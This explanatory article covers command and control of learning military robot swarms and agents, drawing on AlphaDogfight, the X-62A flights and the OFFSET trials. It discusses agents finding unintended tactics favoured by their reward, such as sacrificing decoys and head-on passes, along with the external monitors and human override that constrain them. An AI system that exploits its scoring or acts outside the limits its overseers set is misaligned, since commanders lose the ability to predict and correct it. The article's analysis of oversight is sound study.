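# Command and control of military robot groups that learn new behaviours

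## Command, decision rights and robots that learn

Command and control is how an armed force directs its people and equipment toward a purpose. For most of military history, equipment did what an operator or a written program made it do. Armed forces now also field groups of robotic aircraft, boats and ground vehicles whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers let a program practise a task, often in simulation, and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. Some of these groups are swarms, in which the robots coordinate with one another and a person directs the group rather than each robot. Training can produce behaviour that no engineer wrote and no officer taught, so a commander has to know who may make which decisions and how the group is likely to behave.

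In an invented but ordinary case, a company commander sends eight small ground robots through a village to watch a bridge on the far side. The commander gives them a route and a deadline and forbids them to enter houses. Halfway along, a collapsed building blocks the street, an enemy drone circles overhead, and the radio link to the commander fails. Three robots enter the open square and drive back and forth. The other five reach the bridge through a drainage channel. The drone's operators destroy the three in the square.

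Who had the right to give up three vehicles so that five could pass? No manual describes using robots as decoys, and nobody ordered it. The commander ordered the mission, a soldier watched the control screen, engineers trained the robots, and one of the robots moved first. Nissen and Place (2014), in *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, asked much the same question about aircraft. They cited a Global Hawk that crossed the Pacific without a pilot in 2001, and found it unclear whether the commander, the operator, the engineer or the manufacturer should be held accountable when such a flight goes wrong. The village is a harder case because the robots faced a choice that nobody had foreseen.

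### Command and control

Command is the authority to set a force's purpose and limits, with responsibility for the result. Control is directing and correcting how the force carries out its task. Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, illustrate the difference with a heated room. A person chooses the temperature, and a thermostat switches the heater on or off to keep the room at that temperature. The chosen temperature is the output of command and the input to control. Alberts and Hayes treat a change of purpose during an operation as command, and changes to roles or resources within that purpose as control.

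Steering around the rubble is therefore control, while deciding that the bridge is worth losing three robots comes much closer to command. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Alberts and Hayes argue that it is meaningless unless it includes a position on risk, which the official US definition they quote leaves optional.

NATO defines command as the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces, and control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Niven (2021), in *The Anatomy of Command and Control*, objects that this excludes useful relationships that do not rest on authority, such as those with civilian agencies. NATO's definition also means that only a member of the armed forces can hold command, however capable a robot is. Australian doctrine,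 as set out by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) in *Meaningful Human Command*, distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (make decisions and lead). The robots in the square did something like decision-making, but it is hard to see what it would mean for them to be accountable.

Below command itself lie smaller permissions. A decision right is permission for a named person or machine to make a given kind of decision under stated conditions, and delegation is the grant of such a right to a subordinate, with limits, while the grantor stays responsible. Alberts and Hayes add that a decision right depends on acceptance by others, which may come from law, regulation, practice, role, merit or sheer force of personality. (Among people, rank gives a quick indication of who holds such rights.)

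Alberts and Conley (2015), in *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy*, applied the idea to machines. They define automation as delegating selected decision rights to agents that work within specified rules, and autonomy as delegating decision rights within the intent. They apply the word "autonomy" to humans, robots and software. If the village robots had only rule-bound rights, their permission ended at the rubble and they should have stopped. If they had rights within the intent, somebody has to judge whether the sacrifice fitted it.

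### The C2 approach space

Armies have divided decision rights in very different ways. Working with a NATO research group, Alberts and Hayes proposed three dimensions for comparing them, which together form the C2 approach space ("C2" abbreviates command and control):

- The allocation of decision rights runs from one person holding every right to all members having an equal part in every decision.
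- Patterns of interaction concern who can communicate with whom, by what means and how willingly. At one extreme each member reaches only a superior and a subordinate over a thin link; at the other, everyone can work with everyone.
- The distribution of information concerns who ends up knowing what.

These dimensions are not independent. The allocation of rights shapes the interactions, and both go a long way toward settling where information ends up.

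A centralised force sits near one corner of this space. Headquarters keeps most of the decision rights, messages travel up and down the chain of command, and subordinates receive the information their superiors think they need. A force that practises mission command, in which superiors state what to achieve and subordinates decide how, sits further out but still some way from the opposite corner. Its junior commanders can choose their methods, so they need more contact with their neighbours and a wider view of the operation. Alberts and Hayes had earlier identified at least six successful twentieth-century approaches between the extremes of centralisation, some of which used mission-type orders. They judged that none went far enough to count as self-synchronising, their term for units that coordinate without direction from above.

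Robots can exchange messages easily, but the number of links required makes that far corner hard to reach for a large group. Linking every member of a group of *n* directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 28 for eight robots and 31,125 for 250. For this reason, Alberts and Hayes reject full connection for large forces and favour tight local clusters with a few long links between them.

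They are interested in how a force actually operates, whatever its regulations prescribe. In most modern armies, a junior commander who runs into an ambush will act first and inform headquarters afterwards. If the action falls outside the plan, the allocation of decision rights has changed in practice. Something similar happened in the village. While the radio was down, the robots made choices that the commander may have thought were reserved for people, and the first sign of this was three wrecks in the square.

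### Mission command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces this style of command to Prussia, where Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 set off decades of reform. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke looked for a way to command large armies over long distances. They realised that the officer in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did, and could seize a passing opportunity if he had the authority to act. Under *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, mission-type tactics), a subordinate received a goal, resources and a time frame, and had to adapt to what he saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. Prussia practised this method against Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the German drill regulation of 1888 put it into writing. American regulations of 1905 similarly advised any officer who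 could not forecast the circumstances of an order to "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means".

NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, but commanders apply it unevenly. *Multinational Mission Command* (2025) draws on 33 interviews with senior NATO leaders to examine the gap between doctrine and practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, head of the army's Training and Doctrine Command, concedes that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

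The method demands a lot from subordinates. Alberts and Hayes list the minimum conditions for spreading decision rights widely: people understand the intent, know the possible courses of action and when each one is suitable, trust one another, and are highly competent. Much of this comes from doctrine, the published principles, tactics and procedures that a force teaches its members and expects them to follow. Doctrine also lets one part of a force predict what another will do. A lieutenant who abandons the plan will probably do something the captain could have guessed, because both trained at the same schools.

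A trained robot did not go through those schools, and its commander does not know what it would do in a given situation. Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles of mission command, including trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, with what machines can do. For several of these principles, their answer was "Yes and No", depending on context. Even putting the commander's intent into a form a machine can act on is itself a problem.

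### How training produces a policy

A learned policy is a mapping from what a robot senses to what it does, produced by training rather than written by hand. One common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

Suppose engineers train the village robots in a simulator and score each run for the whole team: ten points for every robot that reaches the bridge, minus four for every robot lost, and minus one for every minute. At first the robots move almost at random. After each run, the training software compares the score with the recent average and adjusts the numbers in the robots' neural network so that moves from better-than-average runs become more likely in similar situations and moves from worse runs become less likely.

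Suppose that when all eight robots take the channel together, the drone finds them, and after twenty minutes four have arrived and four are lost. That scores 40 − 16 − 20 = 4. In a few runs, three robots happen to loiter in the square and are lost while the other five get through, which scores 50 − 12 − 20 = 18. Going home without loss after twenty minutes scores −20. Over thousands of runs, splitting up this way becomes the usual response to a circling drone, although nobody wrote a rule about decoys.

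If the penalty for a lost robot rises from four points to twenty, the split scores −30, the joint dash −60, and going home, still at −20, becomes the best of the three. The change happens at just under 17 points per robot. So the engineer who chose the penalty, perhaps a year before the mission, partly decided how many robots the bridge was worth. Alberts and Hayes treat acceptable risk as part of the intent, which is central to command, but here part of it is set in a training file that the company commander may never have read. This gives the engineers a stronger claim to having "decided" than they first appear to have, even though they knew nothing of this bridge.

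Training also limits the situations in which anyone should trust the policy. Alberts and Hayes observe that an organisation can spread decision rights further when many of its members are familiar with the situation. A situation is familiar to a trained robot if it resembles the training runs, and a commander cannot easily judge that resemblance from a map.

### Four situations for the commander

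Learning in the field is any change to a learned policy after deployment, whether during a mission or between missions. It is separate from autonomy, since a robot can act alone for days on a policy that never changes. Hepworth and colleagues quote an international definition of AI in which "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" are two properties that vary between systems.

**A policy frozen before deployment** leaves the commander best placed to predict what the group will do. The robots that enter the village on Friday carry the same policy as the robots that practised on Monday, so every rehearsal is evidence about the mission. That evidence is limited, because a blocked street may resemble nothing in training. Each robot also reacts to the other seven, so one that starts a few seconds late can change the whole group's arrangement. Still, a commander who has watched two hundred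 rehearsals can say roughly how often the group splits, and that estimate holds as long as conditions stay the same.

**A policy updated between missions** makes part of that record out of date, because the two hundred rehearsals were run with the earlier version. Engineers might retrain the robots overnight on the day's recordings. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared numbers, so training that improves river crossings can also alter behaviour in streets, where nobody was looking for a change. People can at least test the new version before it is used, and somebody can hold the decision right to release it or keep the old one. A unit in daily combat might not take the time to do this.

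**A policy that changes during a mission** removes that moment. After the loss of the three decoys, the other five robots might change their behaviour within the hour because of that one event. By the afternoon, the group may no longer behave as the commander assumed when giving the morning's orders. Robots with different experiences also learn different things, until eight robots have eight different policies. An enemy who knows that the robots are learning can exploit this, for instance by leaving robots in the square alone for a day so that they learn to treat it as safe. Tests beforehand can show how much the policy can change in a given time, and fixed limits outside the learned part can block certain actions whatever happens, but neither lets the commander predict what the robots will do.

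One robot's update can be copied to the rest overnight or in mid-mission. The group then shares one policy again, so the commander does not have to keep track of a different one for each robot. But copying also spreads any mistake that the robot learned from an odd encounter, and robots that would have failed separately then fail together, in the same place and for the same reason. Soldiers pick up new tricks from each other over days, through talk and imitation, so sergeants have time to notice a bad one and stop it, whereas a radio copy may take seconds. The right to send, accept or block an update is therefore a separate decision right, and a force that does not assign it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the software.

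### Three senses of "outside doctrine"

Under the US Defense Department's definition, which Alberts and Hayes quote, doctrine is authoritative but "requires judgment in application", so departing from it is not in itself disobedience. An officer's complaint that a robot group acted outside doctrine could mean any of three things, each of which calls for a different response.

The behaviour may be *forbidden by a rule*. If the decoys had hidden in a house, they would have broken the order, and neither the robots nor the soldier at the screen had the right to choose that. The commander needs a way to prevent or stop forbidden behaviour, whether or not it is new.

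It may be *not covered by any rule*, as in the village example, where the order did not mention sacrificing robots. Who decides then depends on where the force is in the approach space. A strictly centralised force keeps unlisted decisions for headquarters, so the robots should have halted at the rubble whether or not they had radio contact. Under mission command, a human subordinate could act within the commander's intent and would have a duty to do so, but a machine does not necessarily have the same duty. The Prussian reformers gave that latitude to officers who shared an approach to operations and had trained to decide independently.

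Alternatively, the manoeuvre may be *allowed but never seen before*. Suppose standing instructions let the robots choose their own formation and lose up to three of their number. The manoeuvre then breaks no rule and falls within a right that somebody deliberately granted, but it can still go badly. A neighbouring platoon that sees three robots shuttling about in the square may mistake them for broken vehicles and send soldiers to recover them while the drone is overhead. The platoon needed a warning, which the commander could have given only after seeing the manoeuvre in rehearsal.

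## The AlphaDogfight agent and tactics outside the training rules

The village decoys are invented, but in simulated air combat a program has learned a tactic that human pilots' rules restrict. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had each built an agent, a program that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in one-against-one gun combat. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven. Its agent then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, and won all five engagements, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

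The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and two colleagues at the laboratory explain how Heron won. It beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4, largely through accurate gun attacks from the front. Against Banger it scored quickly at the merge, when two approaching fighters pass each other. In the last engagement Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost.

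Training rules restrict head-on gun attacks between human pilots because two jets that point at each other to shoot may collide. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, cites dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. Banger had probably had little practice making or defeating such attacks.

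### What the simulator rewarded

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the Lockheed Martin team, describes the simulator's scoring. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the agent's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. A fight ended after 300 seconds or when one aircraft ran out of health, and dropping below an altitude of 1,000 feet counted as a loss. The paper does not list collisions among the ways a fight could end.

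These numbers partly explain the head-on attack. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,760 feet every second, so they cross the whole scoring zone in about 1.4 seconds. An agent that held its aim throughout would do about 0.7 units of damage. It could do the same damage in the same time from 1,750 feet behind the opponent, but it would first have to out-turn the opponent. Holding the aim is the hard part, because the cone is only about 60 feet across at 1,750 feet. The agents could adjust their controls 50 times a second, and the simulator gave them the position and speed of both aircraft without sensor noise. One of the event's commentators, an Air Force weapons school graduate, called Heron's aim "superhuman" in Aviation Today (2020), but added that nobody has such perfect information in a real theatre of war.

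Most pilots would be reluctant to make a head-on pass because the opponent can shoot back, but an agent in training only received a low score when it lost a fight.

As with the village decoys, training could produce the tactic without anyone thinking of it first. The laboratory's practice opponents learned by self-play. Each new agent fought a collection of earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often, and was added to the collection once it won often enough. Lockheed Martin trained three policies for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose among them. Because damage occurred too rarely for the policies to learn from it alone, the team added rewards based on expert advice. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a weapons school graduate five to nothing, so the machines' advantage under these conditions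 did not depend on one company's method.

### Limits on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the trials, then put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A. This is a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. Agents from four developers flew it first, and the programme skipped a planned phase with smaller drones, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. In September 2023 an agent in the X-62A fought a human pilot in another F-16.

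The agents had been winning in simulations that did not enforce the aircraft's structural limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team added these limits only before the live flights. A policy trained without them could have learned turns that would break a real F-16.

The engineers did not change an older protection that sat outside the learned software. The Air Current describes it as a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, but Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and worked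 up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

The agents still flew at human pilots head-on, but they kept their distance. Valpiani told The Debrief that they did not violate the training rules, which he described as codifying airmen's safety and ethical norms. That is good evidence that a learned policy can fight within those rules. It is harder to judge how much following the rules hurt the agents' performance in combat, because the dogfight results are classified.

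Engineers can put a norm into the training or into a separate filter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a flight test of a neural-network wingman, describes a plan to do both. The training constraints were "desirable but not required", and a monitor outside the network enforced the most important limits. Penalties during training make bad behaviour rarer but don't rule it out, so the monitor was meant to stop what remained.

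Some of these filters rest on a piece of mathematics called a control barrier function. Let *h* be the aircraft's margin from a limit, such as its distance from closed airspace. In the simplest version, the filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 0.2 per second, an aircraft 5,000 feet from the boundary may approach it at up to 1,000 feet per second. At 500 feet it may approach at only 100, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. A fast jet cannot simply stop, so the filter also keeps calculating a backup manoeuvre and steers toward it as the margin shrinks.

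*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft, so the tests did not involve a learned agent. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a filter around a neural-network pilot trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

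### Who could change the software

The agents changed quickly. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or roughly 4,800 lines per flight. Engineers learned to load a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes to load one after take-off. In the terms used earlier, these policies changed between missions. During the earlier flights, the two pilots on board also switched between agents to compare them.

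The safety pilots had the right to switch the agent off, and so in effect did the safety-trip system, a machine permitted to take control from another machine. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine names the official who had the right to approve a new version. At a test school, the engineers, the pilots and their commandant work on the same base and can settle whether to approve it before take-off. A combat squadron that receives an update from a contractor overnight would not have all these people close at hand.

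### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

Much of this work is intended for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that is to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the X-62A is too slow and expensive as a route to a fleet that large. It adds that the X-62A's live engagements had involved no real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat.

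The sensor gap has since narrowed. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Test Pilot School ran two test programmes on the X-62A at once in April 2026. In one, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. In the other, the testers installed an agent from an outside supplier and evaluated new constraints meant to keep it within the operator's limits. Both took about three months. The X-62A still carries test pilots who can disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026), whereas a Collaborative Combat Aircraft will have nobody on board to take over after a safety trip. The flights are evidence of progress on a test aircraft, but they do not show how much learned behaviour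 the Air Force will accept in an operational one.

In 2020 Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said he wanted the agent to handle tactical tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot supervised several aircraft as a "battle manager". Under that plan the flight lead would decide which enemy to engage, what losses to accept and when to leave, and the agent would decide how to manoeuvre. The head-on attack involves both kinds of decision, because it is a manoeuvre that also risks losing an aircraft. The pass lasts only a second or two, so the flight lead would have no time to object. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, insisted that fighter pilots be fully convinced they could trust the uncrewed aircraft before the Air Force bought thousands of them.

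### A swarm trained in a wargame

Dogfighting agents fly alone, but in *The American Way of Swarm*, Schuety and Will (2018), two Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, trained a group of 50 simulated drones to defend a base. The attackers were 150 small ground teams, comparable to mortar crews or snipers. The drones only searched, and other friendly forces removed any attacker they detected from the game.

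The drones had no central controller. Each carried a map of the area on which "heat" marked the squares most worth searching. On each turn a drone usually moved to the hottest neighbouring square, but occasionally it moved at random. Searching a square cooled it. Finding an attacker heated the surrounding squares, which drew other drones in. Six numbers controlled this behaviour, including how often to move at random, how much heat to add after a detection and how far from the base to search.

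A genetic algorithm chose the numbers. It began with 100 nearly random settings for the defenders and 100 for the attackers, and played every pairing 20 times, for a total of 200,000 games. It kept the best tenth of the settings unchanged and filled the remaining places by mixing successful settings and altering some values at random. It then improved each side in turn against the other's best settings, and after 30 generations it had played 780,000 games in two days.

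To measure progress, the officers set the defenders against a fixed group of strong attackers. Each hit added 1% damage to the base, with no upper limit. Average damage fell from just over 120% before training to 70% after the first generation and 41% after the last. Schuety and Will report a reduction of 78–82%, but the figures fit a fall of about 79 percentage points, or about two-thirds in relative terms. The settings before training were nearly random, and nobody compared the trained swarm with a search plan written by experienced officers, so the gain over existing doctrine is unknown.

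The trained drones raised a strong alarm after each detection, stayed near the base and moved at random about one time in five. The attackers learned to strike at once, when only 15 of the 50 drones were in the air. They also learned to fire at every opportunity, although firing slowed them down and made them easier to find. The two officers had not expected such an extreme result. After looking at where the attackers were dying, they suggested that attackers did better by shooting as soon as the base came into range, because drones were sparser far from the base.

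That kind of investigation was possible because people had designed the rules and named the six numbers. Schuety and Will avoided neural networks partly for this reason. The drawback is a narrower search, since the algorithm could adjust the drones' existing behaviours but could not invent new ones.

The simulation made defence easier in other ways. Messages between drones always arrived, and the enemy could not jam them or shoot the drones down. The game had no wind, darkness or hills, and no bystanders whom the drones could mistake for a mortar crew. Schuety and Will recommend field tests before anyone relies on the trained swarm.

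### A fault or a better solution

In 2012 Douglas Lange and colleagues described the problem that such behaviour creates for a commander, who must tell a fault from an odd but better solution. An officer watching the trained swarm on a screen might see one drone leave an area where attackers have just appeared and fly toward empty ground. The officer could not tell from the drone's track whether its sensor had failed or it was making one of the random moves that proved useful in training.

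Recordings are some help in explaining strange behaviour. Heron's staff used a replay tool to study their agent's flight patterns after missions, Janes reports. If one aircraft behaves strangely and others running the same policy in similar conditions do not, broken equipment is the more likely cause. If they all do, the behaviour probably comes from training. It may still be undesirable, so engineers have to find out what it depends on.

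To test the head-on attack, they could make the agent's information about its opponent less precise, add a heavy penalty for collisions and train it again. If the attack disappears, it was a product of the simulator. They could also let human pilots prepare for the attack, since Banger was already lasting longer by the fifth fight. Schuety and Will propose a similar check for swarms. Designers change one assumption, such as doubling the enemy's range from one kilometre to two, train a new adversary under the changed assumption, and pit it against the original swarm. If the swarm then performs much worse, it was relying on the original assumption.

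A sound tactic may still break a rule, and the commander then has to ask what the rule is for. No rule in the simulator covered head-on attacks, but the same attack would break the training rules in an exercise with human pilots. Those rules protect the people in both cockpits, and an uncrewed jet attacking an enemy in wartime has no pilot to protect. The force would still lose an aircraft in a collision, though, and a friendly pilot flying nearby would have good reason to want the rule kept.

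### Forbid, limit or review

A force could forbid unfamiliar manoeuvres by having software compare each one with a library of approved manoeuvres and switch to a simpler program when nothing matched. This would keep a group predictable to others nearby, which matters in exercises and in crowded airspace. But it would have ruled out Heron's most effective attack, and an enemy who learned the library could prepare for everything in it. Switching programs can also be dangerous, because a drone that abandons a search halfway leaves part of the area unsearched. The software would also miss some faults, because an approved manoeuvre can still be the wrong one.

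The X-62A suggests a more permissive arrangement, in which the agent may do anything within hard limits. Nobody has to decide in mid-flight whether a manoeuvre is a good tactic or a fault, provided that it cannot overstress the aircraft or cause a collision with another one. But limits guard only against harms that somebody foresaw, and a cautious limit will sometimes block a good move. Limits on single aircraft also do not prevent weaknesses in the group as a whole. In the base-defence game, attackers who started in the north-west did nearly three times as much damage as those from the next most dangerous quarter, and the swarm could have left that side weak even if every drone had respected its own limits.

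The slowest course is to hold a new tactic for review and then teach it. Operators would save the recording, engineers would test what the tactic depends on, and pilots would fly against it. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, plan something close to the first half of this process. They expect self-play to produce tactics never seen before, and hope to bring real pilots into the same simulation. A named officer would then release the tactic with conditions, such as allowing only uncrewed aircraft to use it, and only when no friendly aircraft is near. Once the tactic is named and described in the manual, a flight lead can order it or rule it out, and a neighbouring unit can recognise it.

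Review takes time and skilled people, and the manual may describe software that no longer exists. At the pace of the X-62A flights, thousands of lines of code could change before the next sortie, so each entry would need to include the software version it covers. An enemy who obtained the manual would also learn the tactic.

Hard limits during the flight and review afterwards are the best combination for a group like this, because no human can assess a 1.4-second pass while it is happening. Outright bans make sense for actions that nobody can undo and for units that have no time to investigate. The reviewing officer must also be free to reject a winning tactic. The head-on attack, for example, should stay out of the manual if it works only when the agent knows its opponent's exact position, however many simulated fights the tactic has won.

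## DARPA's OFFSET trials of one commander directing a large swarm

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which ran from 2017 to 2021, put tactics into software so that a commander could order them quickly. One swarm commander picked named tactics from a menu and sent them to dozens of robots at a time. The aim, according to DARPA's *OFFSET*, was to let small infantry units use more than 250 small aircraft and ground vehicles in a city. A speaker for the programme quoted by MilitaryLeak (2021) did not want that many soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands".

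DARPA held six field experiments, each harder than the last. At Fort Benning in 2019, the robots had to set a perimeter around an objective, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). The last experiment took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete swarm system, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

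Raytheon's team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT, used cheap commercial robots costing $750 to $3,900 each. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the team had hoped to bring 250 robots to Fort Campbell but ended up with 183, made up of 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for bombs, civilians and enemy fighters. Some codes had a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a passing robot, which then had to abandon its task until a medic revived it.

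### From an order to a robot and back

The swarm commander worked in an upstairs room, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the real robots. Before each mission, the team combined tactics into a plan and tested it in simulation. The commander loaded the plan at the start of the mission, then triggered its phases one at a time. In a typical plan, the robots searched for information in the first phase, located an important target in the second and secured it in the third. If the plan did not cover a situation, the commander ordered a tactic from the menu.

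To order a search of one building, the commander points to it in the model and chooses "Surveil". This tactic needs five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander can name the five drones, choose a labelled group, or let a program called the dispatcher pick the nearest free drones with the right cameras. Each drone climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own route over the rooftops, and drops to within a few metres of the ground to scan the walls. It then flies back to where it took off.

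Robots handled many problems without the commander. A blocked drone would hover and look for another route, and one with a low battery could call for a replacement. When a drone stayed stuck, the commander could recall it or send a "Nudge", which moved it a set distance so that it could plan again. A synthetic voice in the headset announced tactics that had failed.

The commander decided which building to search and when, the dispatcher usually selected the drones, and each drone planned its own route. Alberts and Conley would call most of this automation, because the machines used their decision rights within specified rules.

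The swarm commander also had less authority than the job title suggests. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) mentions another team member who was responsible for choosing the plans and tactics and passed them to the commander by voice. One commander complained that a colleague kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks. In the sense used here, the swarm commander mostly exercised control, and people not wearing the headset held command.

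### A tactics library as doctrine

Raytheon's team kept its tactics in a shared library, which served much the same purpose as doctrine in a human force. Each entry named a manoeuvre, listed the kinds of robot it needed and specified how they would carry it out. When the commander ordered "Surveil", the word referred to the same manoeuvre for the dispatcher, the drones and the people watching. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, who led the workload study, compares the tactics to the plays that a quarterback calls and adjusts in American football.

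A library of programmed tactics leaves much less room for judgement than written doctrine. The commander could change a tactic's settings, such as the area to search, but could not order a manoeuvre that nobody had programmed. The team also tailored the menu before each exercise, so whoever did this partly decided what the commander could order.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains how Northrop Grumman organised its system in layers. Each tactic is made up of simpler actions called primitives, which use algorithms that run on the robots. The company wanted operators to be able to build new tactics from these parts without programming a robot. Outside researchers could also add behaviours to Raytheon's system. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes how one group connected its method for spreading robots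 over an area to the Raytheon team's mission planner.

A behaviour that a swarm learned in training would not appear on the commander's menu until somebody wrote an entry for it. Suppose the village robots from the first section had been part of this system and had learned to use decoys. The commander could not have ordered the manoeuvre or forbidden it by name. If three robots had started it anyway during a "Surveil" order, the display would still have labelled them as searching a building. The commander might well have assumed they were stuck and nudged them, which would have ruined the decoy.

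Engineers could test the decoy manoeuvre and then add a menu entry for it, which is the slow review described for air combat. They could instead attach a learned policy to an existing name, so that "Surveil" stays on the menu but the drones carry it out in a new way. This is quicker, but the commander may not notice that the command has changed. OFFSET's planners wanted to send robots new tactics in near real time, according to Air Recognition. With updates that fast, whoever approved a change would also have to tell the commander before the next order.

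DARPA wanted OFFSET to use machine learning and related methods. "Application of artificial intelligence" was one of the six themes of its sprints, which were short projects meant to bring new ideas into the programme. However, the commanders whom Adams and her colleagues studied at Fort Campbell used predefined tactics with adjustable settings. The study's results are therefore evidence about directing a large swarm with a known repertoire. A commander whose robots had learned new manoeuvres would have had more to keep track of.

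A tactic's settings might be the least disruptive place to introduce learning. A program like Schuety and Will's genetic algorithm could tune the default spacing or search height, and the commander would still know roughly what to expect from the tactic's name.

### How hard the commanders worked

Span of control is the number of subordinates one commander can direct effectively. To test it, Adams and colleagues collected data from two swarm commanders during 12 shifts in November 2021. Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks estimated mental, physical, speech and hearing workload from these readings. The researchers took a value for visual workload from an existing model and combined all five into a score from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload.

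The software produced an estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range, equivalent to roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots.

Some periods were much harder than the average. On 16 November the team gave a demonstration for visitors and tried to keep as many of its 91 real robots moving as it could. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The commander was issuing extra orders to clear traffic jams over the launch area. Normally, a commander would have waited for the drones to clear the jams themselves.

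The number of robots does not explain overload very well. The shift with the highest share of overload, about 9%, was in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated robots. A shift of more than three hours on 14 November, with around 90 real robots, had a share of about 0.5%. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated robots.

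A measure called fan-out helps to explain this. Taranta and colleagues take it from earlier work by Olsen and Goodrich. It estimates how many similar robots one person can operate:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

Here *NT*, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its work becomes unacceptable, and *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to deal with it. Suppose an order takes 30 seconds to give and keeps five drones busy for ten minutes. The commander then spends six seconds per drone, and fan-out is (600 + 6)/6, or 101. If the commander has to pick the five drones by hand and the order takes 150 seconds, the time per drone rises to 30 seconds and fan-out drops to 21. If a bad network also means checking each drone every two minutes, fan-out drops to 5.

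(These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the robots work independently. Two robots pushing the same box need more attention than two robots pushing a box each.)

Both commanders found it tiring to choose individual robots, a task the dispatcher software normally handled. One felt "red lined" when the swarm mixed real and simulated drones, because the dispatcher treated both kinds alike. Safety staff were standing near the real drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could hurt somebody.

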